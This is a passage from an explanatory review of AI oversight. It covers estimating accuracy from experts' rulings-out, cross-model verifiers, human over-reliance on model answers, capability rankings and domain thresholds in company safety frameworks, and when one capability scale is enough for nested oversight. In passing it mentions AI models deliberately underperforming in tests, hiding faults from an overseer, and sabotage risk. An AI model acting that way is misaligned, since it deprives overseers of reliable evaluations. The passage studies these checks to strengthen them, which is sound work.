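A correct answer is never the ruled-out option, and a wrong answer is the ruled-out option one time in K − 1, because the expert was equally likely to rule out any of the wrong options. So 1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1), which rearranges to the formula. If there are four options and the system avoids the ruled-out one 95% of the time, its accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%.

Each "no" carries less information than a correct answer does, so the method needs more labels. To match the precision of n correct answers, it takes

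n × (1 + (K − 2) / A)

rulings-out. That is about 3.4 times as many in the example, but 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%. Yin and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested a system on sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. Correct answers put its accuracy at 19%. Rulings-out alone gave 11%, with a standard deviation of 16 points. On medical abstracts, which had fewer categories and many more examples, the two estimates were 70% and 69%, each with a standard deviation of about one point. Combining both kinds of label usually gave a steadier estimate than either did alone.

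The researchers also used these estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining AI models into agents. The resulting agents outperformed hand-designed ones on science questions, maths questions and medical abstracts. These results are encouraging, but the researchers tried both q and the corrected estimate as the guide and reported whichever did better.

Yin and colleagues generated the "yes" and "no" replies in these experiments from answers they already had, rather than asking experts. The results therefore show that the statistics work, but they don't test whether specialists can reliably rule answers out. Real experts might be wrong or unsure, and their fields might overlap. The method also needs a list of possible answers, though Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended work could fit this format. For example, when software fails for an unknown reason, the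 engineers responsible for each part can say whether the fault is in theirs.

Choosing the expert at random makes the labels reusable, because the researchers can collect them once and then test any number of AI systems. Someone checking a particular answer can do much better by sending the question to the relevant specialist. If the AI system diagnoses heart disease, the heart specialist's "yes" or "no" settles whether it chose the right category, while a specialist picked at random from the other fields probably couldn't help. Finding the right specialist is easy here because the system's answer identifies the field. It would be harder with a long piece of work that might contain any kind of fault.

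### Different models as each other's checkers

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested whether one AI model can detect another's errors without being much stronger. One model answers a question. A second, the verifier, reads the question and the answer, and the researchers calculate a surprise score from the probabilities it assigns to the answer's words. The score is 2 if the verifier gives each word a probability of one half, and 100 if it gives each word a probability of one in a hundred. When a Llama model wrongly gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, a Qwen model of about the same size assigned the date a low probability.

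The study used seven small open-weight models. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, the verifier's surprise separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for the answering model's own uncertainty and 0.5 for guessing. Asking the verifier directly whether the answer was correct worked barely better than guessing.

Gorbett and Jana then compared each verifier's success with its lead in accuracy over the model it was checking.

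| Questions | Correlation between the verifier's lead and its success at spotting errors |
|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.12 (may be chance) |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.63 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | −0.22 (may be chance) |

Trivia was the only area where a larger lead clearly helped the verifier. To notice a wrong answer there, the verifier probably has to know the fact, and another model of the same size may not know it either. On MMLU, some of the best results came from models of the same size made by different companies. Gorbett and Jana conclude that a verifier with different training can do as well on MMLU as a much stronger one.

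This supports choosing overseers for their different strengths, but it doesn't tell us much about weak overseers, because every verifier in the study was at least as accurate as the model it checked. The correlations also come from about 15 pairs or fewer on each set of questions, and the same seven models recur in those pairs, so the MMLU result can't rule out a moderate effect of the lead.

The study also shows how checking can fail when errors aren't independent. On MMLU, when a Llama model checked an OLMo model of similar size, its surprise was about nine times as high when only OLMo was wrong as in all other cases, including those where both were wrong. On TriviaQA, one Qwen model's surprise was worse than chance at detecting the errors of a Mistral model with almost the same accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own uncertainty. Gorbett and Jana attribute this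 to shared gaps in knowledge. If they are right, assuming independent errors would have given false confidence in that pair.

They also used surprise to decide which questions to pass to the verifier. They measured success as the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that this recovered, averaged over different numbers of questions passed on. By their formula, passing on questions at random would score 0.5, although the paper describes random choice as scoring 0. Surprise scored 0.80 on MMLU but only 0.63 on the maths questions, a little better than chance. The task was also easier than routing for a panel, because the verifier was usually the better model on everything, so the system only had to decide when to use it.

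People who work with an AI model face a similar choice between trusting their own judgement and trusting the model's. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people assisted by a model had beaten both unassisted people and the model alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that assisted people did well partly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This combines different knowledge well, but it works less well as models learn what people know.

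A new experiment used questions that the participants were unlikely to know anything about, on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The 106 participants saw GPT-4's answers, which were right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. They got 74% right, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested what to look up. They had no knowledge that the model lacked, so they could not improve on its answers, and they would have done slightly better by accepting all of them. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

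### Weaker than a safe model

A ranking would also save a lot of safety testing. Suppose that extra capability never makes a model safer. If all models could be ranked by capability, a company could test only the most capable model it hoped to release. If it judged that model safe, it could use the model's capability as a single threshold and conclude that every model below it is safe too.

In a partial order, if the company finds a model safe, such as Model A from the invented table, the verdict covers only the models that the safe model dominates or exactly matches.

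| | Writing code | Finding security flaws | Reviewing contracts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (tested, safe) | 90 | 70 | 60 | 73.3 |
| Model B | 75 | 55 | 60 | 63.3 |
| Model C | 60 | 85 | 50 | 65.0 |
| New model | 80 | 75 | 50 | 68.3 |

Model B is safe by this reasoning, because it is no better than Model A at anything. Model C has a lower average than Model A, but it needs its own test because it is better at finding security flaws. If it passes, the company knows that models no better than Model A at anything are safe, and so are models no better than Model C at anything. The new model also has a lower average than Model A, but it is in neither group. It is better than Model A at finding flaws and better than Model C at writing code, and a model that is good at both might be able to find a flaw and write a program to exploit it.

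Even dominance isn't always enough to infer that the less capable model is safe, because safety depends on more than ability. The less capable model may have weaker safeguards or worse tendencies. It may also cause accidents that a more capable model would avoid, which contradicts the assumption that extra ability never makes a model safer.

The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of this inference. Companies that sign the code must have independent outside experts evaluate their models for the most serious risks. The wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that they can skip this evaluation if a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator. Benchmark performance is part of the test for similarity. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's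 *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies can also be exempt from publishing summaries of their safety reports for "similarly safe or safer" models. The inference is reasonable if a company compares the models on each dangerous ability separately and also compares their safeguards, but a similar average score would be a poor reason to skip the evaluation.

Companies also reason in the opposite direction, from older models to newer ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, partly from experience with earlier Anthropic models. A ranking doesn't support this inference, because a newer model may have abilities that no earlier one had. Anthropic also cites the models' training and its own tests, and it lists sudden changes in abilities or tendencies as a limitation of the argument.

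### Thresholds by domain

The main company frameworks mostly set a separate threshold for each dangerous domain instead of ranking models overall. Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards for that domain. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also lists areas that OpenAI is still studying, including long-range autonomy and deliberate underperformance in tests.

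With three levels (below High, High and Critical) in each of three categories, a model can have 27 profiles. Many are incomparable, such as Critical in cybersecurity alone and Critical in biology alone. OpenAI doesn't need to decide which is worse, because it attaches different safeguards to different categories. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework, notes that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment. In September 2026, OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to Astra, for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the rating means that with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The rating doesn't measure Astra's knowledge of biology. These rules may soon change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August that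 a new version of the framework was on the way, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), now at version 3.4, has separate thresholds for AI research and for chemical and biological weapons. In 2025 Anthropic split the research threshold in two, with one level for automating the work of junior researchers and another for dramatically speeding up AI progress. The policy describes this speed-up as fitting two years of progress into one, and Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it means progress in AI's aggregate capabilities. Checking the second level therefore still requires measuring general progress on a single scale, which is why the company's capability index matters.

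Anthropic has also used a general comparison as a precaution. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it was increasingly hard to be confident that a model was below the research threshold, so the company promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". The EU similarly uses a single number, applying its stricter rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code's drafters warn in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* that this threshold may soon stop picking out the right models. Using one scale to add scrutiny is safer than using it to excuse models from scrutiny, but it can still miss a small model with one dangerous skill.

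Domain thresholds have their own weakness because they treat each ability separately. Suppose the company with Models A and C sets its limits at the highest scores it has found to be safe: 90 for code, 85 for security flaws and 60 for contracts. A model with all three scores would pass, but the company has never tested a model that good at both writing code and finding flaws. The limits are justified only if a model that reached all of them at once would be safe. Otherwise the company has to lower them, which would restrict some harmless models, or describe the boundary with several whole profiles. Such a boundary could need up to seven of OpenAI's 27 possible profiles.

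Thresholds also matter only if companies act on them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) found that xAI tied its releases to benchmark thresholds but didn't define how it would make the final decision. Under xAI's framework, the benefits of release might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark.

### When one scale is good enough

A defender of general rankings can reply that incomparability matters little in practice, because one factor accounts for most of the differences between AI models. If a model that is ahead overall is nearly always ahead in each field, a single scale is a good enough approximation and takes much less work than measuring every field.

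The reply is right when the overseer's average lead is large compared with how much its lead varies between kinds of fault. Suppose the lead is normally distributed across twelve kinds of fault, with an average of 400 points. If the standard deviation is 50 points, the smallest of the twelve leads will typically be about 320. The overseer then catches about 86% of the faults it is worst at catching, close to the 91% that a 400-point lead predicts. If the standard deviation is 200 points, the smallest lead will typically be about 75, and the overseer catches only about 60% of those faults.

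A strong general factor doesn't ensure that a particular pair of systems meets this condition. If benchmarks correlate at 0.8, the differences between models in a single field are typically half as large as their differences in general ability (√(0.2 / 0.8) = 0.5). Differences of that size are small compared with the gap in general ability between models several generations apart. But nested oversight deliberately pairs systems that are close in general ability, and their differences in a single field may be larger than that gap. The correlations also come from tests of how well models do tasks, and models may differ more in how well they check work.

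One scale can also be good enough when the mix of faults is known and stable. In the opening example, the single-scale prediction was 64% and the true average was 63%. A company could safely use a single scale to estimate how many ordinary coding and legal errors will get through next month, provided that the agent isn't trying to hide them and training against the overseer isn't changing the mix.

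This reply is weakest for human overseers, because their strengths differ too much from AI models' for a general factor found among models to predict which faults people will catch. A person's lead in each field has to be measured by testing that person, or people with similar expertise, on faults the testers already know about.
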